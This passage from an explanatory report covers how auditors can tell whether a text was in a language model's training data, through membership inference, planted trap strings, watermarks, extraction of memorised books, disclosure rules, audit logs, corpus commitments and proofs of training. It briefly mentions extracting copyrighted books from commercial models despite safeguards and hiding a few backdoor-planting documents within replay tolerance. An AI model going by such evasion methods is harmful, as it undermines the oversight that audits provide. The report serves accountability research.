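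- Later articles differ in date and subject.
- Articles from just before and just after the model's cutoff date are more alike, but the developer may have copied the site a year earlier. None of the "before" articles would then be in the corpus.
- Unpublished drafts differ from the finished text, and publication leaves traces elsewhere on the web.

Zhang and colleagues use Harry Potter to illustrate the last problem. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model that had never seen the books would still predict the published version better than a version about Leo Osborne, because the web is full of reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the developer had trained on the books.

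A sound test needs controls the model has not seen, a random choice of which version to publish, and a published version that does not influence other pages.

### A framework for documents, collections and subsets

The November 2026 framework by Niu and colleagues controls error rates if the auditor has suitable unseen documents. It scores each document in four steps:

1. The auditor cuts the document into chunks and computes several loss-based statistics for each. A formula fitted to documents whose status the auditor already knows combines these into one score.
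2. The auditor turns each chunk's score into a p-value by comparing it with the scores of unseen chunks.
3. The document's score is the average of cot(πp) over its chunks.
4. The auditor compares this score with those of unseen calibration documents that played no part in the earlier steps:

p = (1 + number of calibration documents that score at least as high) / (number of calibration documents + 1)

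The third step keeps a few telling passages from being outweighed by the rest of a long document. A chunk with a p-value of 0.5 contributes 0, while one with a p-value of 0.001 contributes about 318. In a paper with eight chunks, one chunk at 0.001 produces a score of about 40 even if the other seven contribute 0.

To judge a whole collection, the framework compares the distribution of its scores with that of the calibration documents. It then shuffles the two groups many times to see how often chance produces as large a difference. To pick out individual documents, it uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values and finds the largest rank r that satisfies:

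r-th smallest p-value ≤ (r / m) × q

The auditor reports the r documents with the smallest p-values. On average, at most a share q of the reported documents will be false accusations. With 99 calibration documents, no p-value can be below 0.01, so an auditor who tests 50 documents with q at 10% will report either at least five of them or none.

Niu and colleagues tried the framework on four datasets. Three of them tested all its parts:

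| Texts | Model | AUC | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate | Members the procedure identified when they made up half the collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers from the Pile | Pythia-6.9B, in pretraining | 0.755 | 15.6% | Under 10% |
| Synthetic educational text (Cosmopedia) | Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned for ten passes | 0.848 | 15.2% | Under a third |
| Medical questions and answers (HealthCareMagic) | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned for two passes | 0.970 | 53.5% | About 75% |

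The plain loss test reached an AUC of 0.534 on the scientific papers, so combining the evidence helped a great deal. Collections were much easier to judge than single papers. When half the papers in a collection had been in the training data, the collection test flagged about 75% of collections of 30 papers and all collections of 100. A publisher could therefore get good evidence that a developer had used its journal without being able to identify most of the articles used.

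The fourth dataset, BookTection, treats 105 books published by 2021 as likely members and 60 books from 2023 as non-members. It has the same weakness as the early studies, because the difference in publication dates could account for part of a test's success.

The guarantees depend on exchangeability: an unused suspect document and a calibration document could swap places without changing the statistics. If differences in topic, date or source break this symmetry, the permitted error rate rises by up to δ, which measures the size of the departure from exchangeability and which the auditor cannot observe directly. On the medical records, the share of false accusations was normally below the 10% limit, but it exceeded the limit when the calibration set contained too many long answers and only a tenth of the suspect records had been used in training.

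An outside auditor may struggle to meet these requirements. Niu and colleagues suggest that the developer could supply some documents known to be in or out of the training data, but a developer that refuses to disclose its corpus may refuse this too. A newspaper can be sure that a model was not trained on articles published after the model's release, but those articles are newer than the suspect ones.

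### What the tests detect in larger models

Shi and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on larger models. They used OLMo 2, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters and public training data. They matched members and non-members by quality, date and wording where they could, and discarded any non-member if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training corpus. A word-counting classifier could not distinguish the two groups.

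The best two of 18 methods reached an average AUC of 0.68. One of them was Zlib, which is among the oldest and simplest. Detection improved as models grew from 1 to 13 billion parameters but barely improved further at 32 billion.

Detection depended more on the type of text than on the model's size. The more effective methods averaged an AUC of 0.50 on academic papers and 0.62 on general web text, but 0.88 on problems from the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. On the newer OLMo 3 models, the five best methods reached 0.95 to 1.00 on those problems. Repetition in the corpus does not explain the difference. This is encouraging for auditors looking for leaked benchmark questions of this kind, but a newspaper article or a single pathogen protocol would probably be much harder to detect.

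More computing power does not remove the difficulty. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* to learn how a model's loss on a text depends on whether the text was in its training corpus. An outside auditor could not afford this for a commercial model. Even with 128 comparison models per test, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for models of up to a billion parameters under normal training conditions. When the researchers halved the dataset and trained a small model on it twice, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

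*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) offers two explanations for the attacks' weak results. A model that sees each text once among billions may retain little of it. The corpus may also contain so many passages similar to the "unseen" text that this text is not really new to the model. A better test could help with the first problem, but the second makes it less clear what it means for a text to have been in the training data.

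Owners who have no unseen texts could try to generate some. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes that an arbiter train a generator on the owner's writing, use its output as the unseen set, and correct for the remaining differences between the two. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested this approach on sets of 2,000 items, about the size of a benchmark. A classifier could easily tell real text from synthetic, and the method missed datasets the model had trained on and flagged ones it had not. The difference between real and synthetic text largely vanished when the generator had been trained on nearly the full dataset, which suggests the approach suits large archives better than small benchmarks.

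### Publishing one string out of a thousand

An owner can avoid most of these problems by creating the controls before publication. The owner generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random to publish with the text, and keeps the other 999 secret. After a model is released, the auditor computes the model's loss on all 1,000 strings.

If the developer did not use the published string, the draw has no connection with the model's losses. Each of the 1,000 strings was equally likely to be the published one, so the published string is equally likely to have any rank. Zhang and colleagues show that the chance of a rank of k or better is then at most:

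p-value = k / number of strings

If the published string has the lowest loss, k is 1 and the p-value is 1/1,000 = 0.001. If 19 unused strings have lower losses, k is 20 and the p-value is 0.02. The auditor does not need to know what is in the corpus or how the developer trained the model. A benchmark's canary string can serve the same purpose if its author drew it at random and can produce the alternatives.

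Zhang and colleagues recommend using a meaningless string that only crawlers are likely to read, such as one hidden in a web page. People won't discuss or quote such a string elsewhere the way they would a fictional hero's name.

Several weak results can add up to a strong one. *RepoMark* (2025) applies this idea to code by having the owner create several versions of each file with different variable names and publish one. Suppose an owner makes ten versions of each of 20 files. If the model wasn't trained on the published versions, their ranks should average 5.5 and add up to about 110. A sum of 70 or less would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times, even though its average rank of 3.5 would be weak evidence for any one file.

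### How long and how often

The p-value guards against false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the test will notice a string the developer did use. Meeus and colleagues measured this with "copyright traps", which are invented passages inserted in books. They placed them in the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. The table gives AUCs for the ratio test:

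| Length of trap | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

The model was trained on the modified books twice, so 1,000 copies of a trap meant 2,000 exposures. Even in the best case, roughly a quarter of unused traps would rank ahead of the published one, so a single trap would rarely produce a p-value near 0.001. Unusual wording made traps easier to detect. For the longest and most frequent traps, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for predictable text to 0.8 for surprising text.

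A thousand copies of a 100-token trap add 100,000 tokens, about the length of an average book in the study. A novelist couldn't publish a book with that much repeated text, but a news site could spread hidden copies over thousands of pages. The researchers confirmed that a crawler picked up a trap from an invisible part of a page.

Larger models need fewer copies of a string for it to be detectable. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) examined BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model whose training data contained cryptographic hashes that people had posted on Stack Exchange. These hashes look like random strings, so the researchers could compare the model's loss on them with its loss on new random strings. Hashes that occurred more than 90 times were reliably detectable at a false-alarm rate of about 5%. One 128-character hash gave a very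 strong signal after only 12 occurrences, while 32-character hashes needed more than 100.

Wei and colleagues also trained small models to see what makes such a "data watermark" detectable. The model's loss on the string fell as more documents contained it, but only slightly beyond about 200 documents. With longer strings, the losses on unused strings varied less, which made a low loss easier to recognise. A larger corpus weakened the signal and a larger model strengthened it. That may explain why detection took far fewer copies of a string in BLOOM than in CroissantLLM, which had less than a hundredth of BLOOM's parameters and several times as much training text.

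### Deduplication and less visible watermarks

Repeating a string makes it detectable, but also makes it more likely to be removed by deduplication. Software that compares whole documents doesn't remove copies in different articles. Some developers also delete any passage of 50 or more tokens that occurs elsewhere in the corpus, which could remove nearly every copy of a 100-token trap.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) avoided this in *Mosaic Memory* by varying the copies. They inserted ten versions of each 100-token trap into books and fine-tuned CroissantLLM on the books. The AUC was 0.90 with ten identical copies, 0.87 with four tokens changed in each version, and 0.68 with 32 changed, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. Four evenly spaced changes per version are enough to keep the shared passages below 50 tokens. These AUCs come from fine-tuning on 100 books, so they don't show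 that ten copies would be enough in pretraining.

A random string is also easy to remove once somebody notices it. Wei and colleagues tried replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. Readers can't see the change, but it alters how the text is tokenized. A developer could undo the substitution by converting the characters back, and the signal weakens if many owners use the method.

Other watermarks are in the choice of words. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the owner's software rewrites the text to use more green ones. A model trained on enough of that text becomes more likely to produce green words too. Zhang and colleagues cite a case where the watermark was detected with as little as 5% of the training text carrying it. A 5% share is realistic for a fine-tuning dataset but not for one newspaper's text in a pretraining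 corpus.

Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Perturb Your Data*, report detecting text that made up less than 0.001% of the training corpus. Their software writes several paraphrases of a text and selects one to which a scoring model assigns about the same probability as the original. The auditor later compares the suspect model's token probabilities with the scoring model's. The owner has to publish the paraphrase instead of the original, which may be acceptable for product descriptions but would not be for poetry.

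### Making the model recite

When a model reproduces a long passage, a judge can understand the evidence without statistics. Zhang and colleagues accept this evidence as sound if the passage is long and hard to guess and the prompt doesn't reveal it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (A. Feder Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum length as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Shorter matches may be common phrases.

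Some models go far beyond this minimum. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of several books, and all of some. Memorisation varied widely, though, and most models had memorised little of many other books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) shows that long parts of copyrighted books can also be extracted from commercial models, despite their safeguards.

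Cooper wrote the 2026 note because people considering lawsuits wanted to cite another paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. That paper reports that fine-tuned commercial models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. The researchers divided each book into excerpts of a few hundred words and had GPT-4o summarise each one. They then asked the fine-tuned model to expand each summary into a full passage 100 times. They counted a word in the book as memorised if any output contained it in a matching run of at least five words.

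Cooper objects that five words are too few and that the summaries can leak the book's wording. A book of 300 excerpts would produce 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book, so many could match by chance. The researchers removed runs of five words that also appeared in the prompt, but this doesn't catch shorter or indirect hints. Cooper has co-written extraction studies that use a different measure, but the criticism is convincing because the paper lacks a negative control. Running the same procedure on a book that could not have been in the model's training data would show how much of the 85–90% arises without memorisation. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine.

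A recited passage also doesn't show which copy the developer used. The model may have learned a famous paragraph from reviews that quote it, though quotation is much less likely to explain a whole chapter. Failure to recite a text is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it, since models memorise few texts word for word. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between whether they could extract a text and whether membership inference detected it, so an auditor should try both extraction and membership inference.

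### Hidden probabilities and rewritten data

Most of these tests need the probability of each token, which many commercial services withhold. Shi and colleagues tested three methods that use only the model's answers or samples of its output, and their average AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.52, about the same as chance. Without probabilities, an auditor of ordinary text must therefore rely mainly on extraction.

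Watermarks can still work if the data were used for fine-tuning. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) checks a model's output for the words the key favors, focusing on places where several words would have fit. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) proves a limit on false alarms, and its watermark remained detectable after light edits and when only part of the dataset was used.

A developer who wants to hide its sources can do more than lightly edit them. In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 7,000 patient-doctor conversations from HealthCareMagic and imagined a developer who claims to have used only synthetic conversations from ChatGPT. In one version the developer paraphrased the real conversations before training on them, and in another it trained one model on them and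 used that model to teach a second.

In both cases, a loss-based test wrongly rated the ChatGPT conversations as more likely to be in the training data. It made the same error when the developer had used a different part of the real data from the one the auditor tested, so paraphrasing does not fully explain the result. The comparison was unfair from the start because synthetic conversations are simpler and easier to predict.

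Huang and colleagues propose having the model generate many texts and comparing their meaning and vocabulary with the owner's data. Words typical of HealthCareMagic, such as "query" and "ChatDoctor", survived both forms of disguise. The method needs only the model's output, but it can't easily distinguish the owner's data from other data in the same style. If the developer had used a similar archive from another clinic, the auditor would need that archive for comparison to avoid a false accusation.

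### False claims and registered controls

Owners can cheat as well. After a model's release, an owner could test 1,000 random strings, pick the one with the lowest loss and claim to have published it years earlier. The p-value would be 0.001 every time. An owner could also plant 100 strings and report only the best result, which would reach 0.001 by luck about 10% of the time. In tests with ordinary text, an owner could supply clumsy drafts as the "unseen" set to make it look as if the model had been trained on the published articles.

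Provenance signals could prevent much of this by fixing the dates and the controls in advance. A newspaper could proceed as follows:

1. It generates 1,000 strings, numbers them, and deposits a hash of the list with an independent body, which dates it.
2. A public lottery held after that date determines which string to use.
3. The newspaper adds the string to its pages, and a web archive keeps dated copies of them.
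4. In an audit, the newspaper hands over the list. The auditor checks it against the hash, confirms from the archive that the right string was online before training, and ranks the losses.

If the published string ranks first, the auditor can report that a model without access to it would produce this result at most once in 1,000 times. The newspaper would have to register how many strings it had planted and tested, so that the auditor could allow for repeated attempts. The result is evidence that the model was trained on the string, but not necessarily on the article, because someone could have copied the string alone to another site. Archived pages can't rule that out, but a search for other copies would help.

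An audit can also make the controls unusable in later audits. If the auditor tests the model through the developer's own service, the developer receives all 1,000 strings and could train its next model on them. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* raises the same concern about disclosed held-out texts. The newspaper would need a new list for each audit, or the auditor would need to test a copy of the model that the developer cannot monitor.

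Benchmark authors could apply the method to the questions themselves. An author with 400 questions could publish 200 of them, chosen at random, and register hashes of the rest. If the model's average loss is lower on the published half, the auditor can repeatedly split the 400 questions into random halves to see how often chance produces a gap that large. The Harry Potter objection matters less here because a model that learned the published questions from a study guide also has an inflated score, even if the developer removed the original file.

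None of this helps with articles already online, because no one selected them at random or set controls aside. Dated archive copies can still help an auditor choose comparison texts from the same months and exclude articles that changed later. That makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't give the auditor a known false-positive rate, as random selection would have.

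## Disclosure duties, audit logs and proofs of training

Outsiders could use a developer's own records to answer many of the questions that tests on a finished model leave open, provided they can check those records. Since August 2025, the EU has required developers to publish a short account of their training data. A similar California law had its first deadline in January 2026.

### The EU's summary of training content

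Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including those that release their models under open-source licences, to publish a summary of the training content. Providers have to use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers every stage of training from pretraining to fine-tuning, but not the pages a chatbot retrieves while answering a question.

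| Kind of data | What the provider must disclose | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets, including Common Crawl | The name and link of each "large" dataset, and a general description of the rest | The names of smaller datasets |
| Pages from the provider's own crawlers | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the collection period, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and all page addresses |
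| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for which media | The licensors and the works |
| Other private datasets | Names that are already public, and a general description of the rest | Names that are not yet public |
| User data | Which of its services supplied the data | The amount |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it | The documents those models worked from |

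A dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its kind that the developer used, measured after filtering. A developer with 10 trillion tokens of public text therefore doesn't have to name a dataset smaller than 300 billion tokens. Benchmarks and any likely collection of pathogen protocols are far smaller, so the summary will rarely reveal leaked test questions or hazardous material, though it can help a large publisher.

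The 10% rule also favours large sites. If a developer's crawler collected text from a million domains, the list would contain 100,000 of them. These probably supplied most of the text, but the owners of the other 900,000 could not tell from the list whether their sites were used. Small companies only have to list 5% of the domains they scraped or 1,000, whichever is lower. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, adds that it is unclear whether developers should rank domains separately for text, images and other media, or how they should measure size. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped and used a site that is not on the list, but this is voluntary.

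A list of domains could have helped Like Company, since Szpunar found nothing to support the company's assumption that Google had trained on its articles. But a developer has to list domains only for pages that it crawled itself or had crawled on its behalf. If it takes all its web text from Common Crawl, it has to name Common Crawl but doesn't have to list any domains.

The provider has to describe which opt-out protocols it and its dataset suppliers honoured, but not how many pages it removed as a result. The form is just as vague about other quantities. Its middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two developers who tick the same box could have used amounts of text that differ by a factor of 10,000.

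### The summaries published so far

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed 242 measures for grading the summaries. The measures cover transparency, such as whether the information is clear and complete, and usefulness, meaning whether a reader can find the document, understand it and act on it. By 12 January 2026 they had found only five summaries to grade. None came from OpenAI, Google or xAI, and this was still true in March, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press.

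Many more appeared as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, had found 39 by 7 August. A later count in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* reached 80, with another 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none. These are some of its grades:

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
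| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The researchers graded published documents and did not have most developers' corpora. A good grade therefore shows that a provider filled in the form clearly and fully, but not that the answers are true.

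The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes the flaws in the weaker summaries. No provider named the websites it crawled, although the template requires this. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl without specifying the release, which an auditor needs in order to find the robots.txt files from the time of the crawl and check whether site owners had refused. Some providers, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, which leaves site owners unsure which user agent to block. Other answers were too vague to hold a company to, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content.

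The list of missing summaries is preliminary. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and may not need a second one if both come from the same base model. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that providers might stretch this grace period by presenting new models as updates of old ones. Claude Opus 4.5, which can recite BIG-bench's canary string, came out after the duty began and is on the list.

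### What regulators can demand

The AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). On 24 August, it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission chose companies that had published no summary or had not answered earlier informal questions (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, August 2026).

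Companies must answer a formal request. If a company does not, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. It can also evaluate models and order a company to take specific measures. The fine for a missing or deficient summary can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers let the AI Office obtain much more information than the public form provides, but companies still write their own answers to its requests, and the Office does not check individual works. Its new whistleblower tool may be more useful than these requests for finding hidden data, because an employee may know of a dataset that does not appear in any document.

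California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training datasets. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) considers an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained Grok on one of her drawings. The summary may give her a dataset's source and collection period, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. She would have to search the dataset herself, if it is public.

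xAI sued to stop California from enforcing the law against it. A federal judge refused a temporary block, and xAI asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court on 18 November 2026 to reverse that decision. The court had not published a ruling by 28 November. California argues that informing the public is "an important governmental interest", according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

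### What a log would have to record

Neither law requires a public record for each document, but an auditor needs one to check an opt-out. Take a newspaper article that a developer's crawler fetched in May 2026. To show a year later that the newspaper had not refused training, the developer would need records from every step between the fetch and the training run:

| Step | What to record | What an auditor can check with it |
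|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Address, time, user agent, hash of the page, and the robots.txt, headers and tags received | What the owner's signals were at that moment |
| Purchase or download | Supplier, dataset version, date, hash and contract | Whether the terms covered training |
| Text extraction | Hash of the extracted text, with a link to the original page | Which page the text came from |
| Filtering and deduplication | The rule applied, and the identifiers of all dropped copies | Whether a dropped copy carried a refusal |
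| Training | Dataset version, order of the data, and hashes of saved weights | Whether the item reached the model, and at which stage |

The log should keep the signal itself, not just the crawler's conclusion that it could use the page. Software can misread a file, and the meaning of a label can change, as the IETF's definition of AI training did within a year. Storing the signals need not take much space. One version of a robots.txt file can cover thousands of pages, so the log can keep each version once and refer to it by its hash.

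*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposes adding decisions to these technical records. Developers already use software that tracks datasets and training runs, but it often omits who approved a change and why. The proposed log would include approvals to start training and any exceptions granted for particular data sources. Those exceptions could be important evidence in a dispute over opt-outs. An opted-out page might enter a corpus through a software error, but a signed exception for its website would show that someone decided to use it.

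A developer could still edit the log after a complaint. One way to expose this is to include in each entry the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

H is a hash function. If somebody deletes an entry from May, every later hash changes. The developer could recalculate them all, so an outsider has to hold a recent hash for comparison.

### Committing to a corpus

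A commitment applies the same idea to the whole corpus. The developer publishes one short fingerprint before training and can later prove what any single item contained, without revealing the others. It works as follows:

1. The developer hashes each item together with its source, date, signal, licence and a random number.
2. It combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. This structure is called a hash tree or Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root.
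3. It publishes the root before training begins, and an independent body records the date.
4. The auditor chooses items at random, and the developer reveals them.

With four items, the tree looks like this:

```
                      root = H(P, Q)
          P = H(A, B)                Q = H(C, D)
A = H(item 1)  B = H(item 2)  C = H(item 3)  D = H(item 4)
```

If the auditor picks item 3, the developer hands over the item along with D and P. The auditor hashes the item to get C, combines C with D to get Q, and combines P with Q to get the root. If the result equals the published root, item 3 and its recorded signal have not changed since publication. Even with a billion items, the developer has to supply only 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

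The random number protects the items the auditor did not pick. The auditor sees D and, without the random number, could guess item 4, hash the guess and compare the result with D.

A matching root shows that a record is unchanged, but the record may have been inaccurate from the start. The auditor therefore also has to compare the revealed signals with the robots.txt files in a web archive. If 1% of the items had false records that the archive could expose, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them 5% of the time. If one item in a million had such a record, the auditor would need a sample of about 3 million to have the same chance of finding one. Random sampling can therefore reveal widespread disregard for opt-outs, but it probably won't find a handful of hazardous documents.

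The developer can also use the tree to show that a website is absent. If it sorts the items by address first, it can reveal two neighbouring items whose addresses fall on either side of the website's. This proves absence only if the whole tree is sorted, because a dishonest developer could have put the site's pages elsewhere in it. The check would also miss copies of the pages on other sites.

The larger problem is that the committed corpus may differ from the one the developer trained on. A developer could commit to 100 million licensed documents, train on those plus a million pirated books, and pass every check described so far.

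### Linking the corpus to the weights

To close this gap, the developer has to show that training on the committed data produces the released weights. The three main approaches differ greatly in the certainty they provide and the computation they require.

The proof of training that needs the least computation is proof-of-training-data, which Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed. The developer gives the auditor the data in training order, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The auditor picks a few segments of the run, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and compares the results. The auditor can also test the checkpoints directly, because a model briefly predicts text unusually well just after training on it. If a checkpoint doesn't show this effect for the data declared for the preceding segment, the declaration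 is probably false.

These checks have to tolerate small differences, because repeating the same training on different hardware gives slightly different weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) argue in *OPEN-1B* that a developer could hide data within that tolerance. They note that a few documents are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The same objection applies to a small file of benchmark answers, though a million pirated books would be much harder to hide.

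Zero-knowledge proofs offer more certainty. They let an auditor verify that a computation was correct without seeing its input data. Akgül and colleagues use them to prove that a fine-tuned model resulted from a public starting model, a declared training program and a committed dataset. Their method covers only LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them.

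Proving one training step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds. The final proof was 4 to 6 megabytes, and an auditor could check it in less than 0.2 seconds. The proof required simplified arithmetic, which raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2% to 3%.

Pretraining is a much larger job. If each proved step covers 2,048 tokens, a corpus of 400 billion tokens would need about 195 million proofs, which would take a single machine more than a century at the faster rate. Many machines could share the work, but each proof would also take longer because pretraining updates all the weights.

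Secrecy also depends on the type of proof. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) warn that people often call proofs "zero-knowledge" when they are merely short, and a short proof doesn't necessarily hide the data.

### OPEN-1B, a run that anyone can repeat

The company Gensyn took the third approach with OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters. An auditor can repeat any step of its pretraining and should get the same weights, down to the last bit.

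This is difficult because computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) split each sum among thousands of parallel units, and different GPU models split it differently. Gensyn's software, RepOps, fixes the order on all supported hardware. It also makes random numbers depend only on a published seed and a position, so the data arrive in the same order whether the auditor uses one GPU or 48.

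Gensyn trained the model on 400 billion tokens in 27.8 days of computing with 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs. It published the corpus, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for each of the 80,957 steps. An auditor can repeat a step and compare the resulting hash with the published one.

At the cluster's speed per GPU, a single H100 would take roughly 22 minutes to replay a typical step and more than three and a half years to replay the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check different steps. If undeclared data had affected 1% of the steps, replaying 300 steps chosen at random would probably find at least one. If it had affected only one step, 100 replays would have about a one in 800 chance of finding it, so complete certainty requires checking every step.

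The researchers estimate that exact repetition is about five times slower than ordinary software on the same GPUs. At that rate, a three-month training run would take 15 months or need five times as many chips. The estimate excludes hashing, which Gensyn did at every step of the real run. With hashing, their speed measurements imply a slowdown of 6.7 times. Some of the slowdown should be avoidable, and the researchers expect to eliminate nearly all of the part caused by hashing.

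To save time, Gensyn used 8-bit numbers for most of the calculations, which may also have reduced the model's quality. By the end of training, OPEN-1B's loss had drifted about 0.2 from that of an ordinary 16-bit version, and was presumably higher. OPEN-1B averaged 50.1 on a standard set of ten tests, compared with 61.5 for the similar OLMo 2 1B. But OLMo 2 1B had ten times as much training text, so this gap is little evidence about the method.

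Gensyn describes RepOps as proprietary, so auditors also have to trust it or test it independently. The published replay covers only pretraining, so anyone who fine-tunes the model would have to document that stage separately.

### A developer who leaves data out

A developer that wants to train on a newspaper's articles despite the newspaper's refusal could leave them out of the commitment and train on them anyway. It could also include them with a false record, for example one listing them as text from a site that allows training.

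| Check | Articles missing from the commitment | Articles committed with a false record |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Not detected | Not detected |
| Commitment with random samples | Not detected | Detected if a sample includes one and an outside source contradicts the record |
| Proof-of-training-data | Probably detected if there are many, probably not if there are few | No better than the commitment alone |
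| Zero-knowledge proof | Detected, for any training the proof covers | No better than the commitment alone |
| Full replay, with a public corpus | Detected, if someone replays an affected step | Detected if anyone recognises the text |

All the proofs of training have the limit shown in the second column. They check calculations, which are the same whether the label on an article is true or false. For example, two thirds of OPEN-1B's corpus comes from DCLM-Baseline, a collection of web pages, and 13.3% from FineWeb-Edu. Gensyn added three filters of its own, none for opt-outs, and other researchers have found many pages in FineWeb-Edu from sites that now refuse AI crawlers. A perfect replay would confirm that Gensyn trained on those pages, but not that it was allowed to. Because the corpus is public, outsiders can at least look up the signals themselves.

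Trusted hardware could make false records harder to create. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a chip that can certify which program it ran. If a crawler ran inside one, the developer could prove that a particular robots.txt file came from the newspaper's server. Allen and colleagues note that such a certificate confirms the source of data, not its truth, but that is enough for an auditor who wants to know what the file contained. However, the developer could still run a second, undisclosed crawler outside the trusted hardware.

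Hidden data can also enter a model before the proof begins. Akgül and colleagues start from a public model, so their proof doesn't cover whatever its developer used in pretraining. OPEN-1B avoids this by starting from random weights generated from a published seed. Neither method covers the data behind synthetic text from another model. A developer could train a private model on the refused articles, have it write questions and answers about them, and honestly commit to the result as synthetic data.

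Some breaches leave no trace in the training run. In the case against Anthropic, the judge objected to the company's permanent library of pirated books, regardless of which ones it later used for training. If a developer downloaded a pirated book but never trained on it, only acquisition records or a witness could reveal the download.

### Trade secrets and personal data

Developers object that detailed disclosure would show competitors how they select and mix their data. The European Commission accepted much of this argument. Its template doesn't require the exact mix of sources, and it requires almost nothing about licensed data because those rightsholders already have contracts. That protects the parties to a contract, but it doesn't help a photographer who suspects that an agency licensed her pictures without permission.

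The high grades for Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative show that even small organisations can complete the form properly, so the workload is a poor excuse for large companies not to. The grades are weaker evidence about whether completing it would expose trade secrets, because organisations that already document their data openly have less to lose from disclosure.

Commitments avoid most of the conflict over secrecy. The root reveals nothing useful to a competitor, and the developer can show the sampled items to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. A zero-knowledge proof can hide even those items. By contrast, anyone can replay OPEN-1B's training only because the whole corpus is public. A developer with licensed articles, private messages or medical records could not lawfully publish them, and publishing hazardous documents would defeat the aim of controlling them. Such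 a developer could instead let selected auditors replay steps on its own premises, but that would give up the public scrutiny that Gensyn intended.

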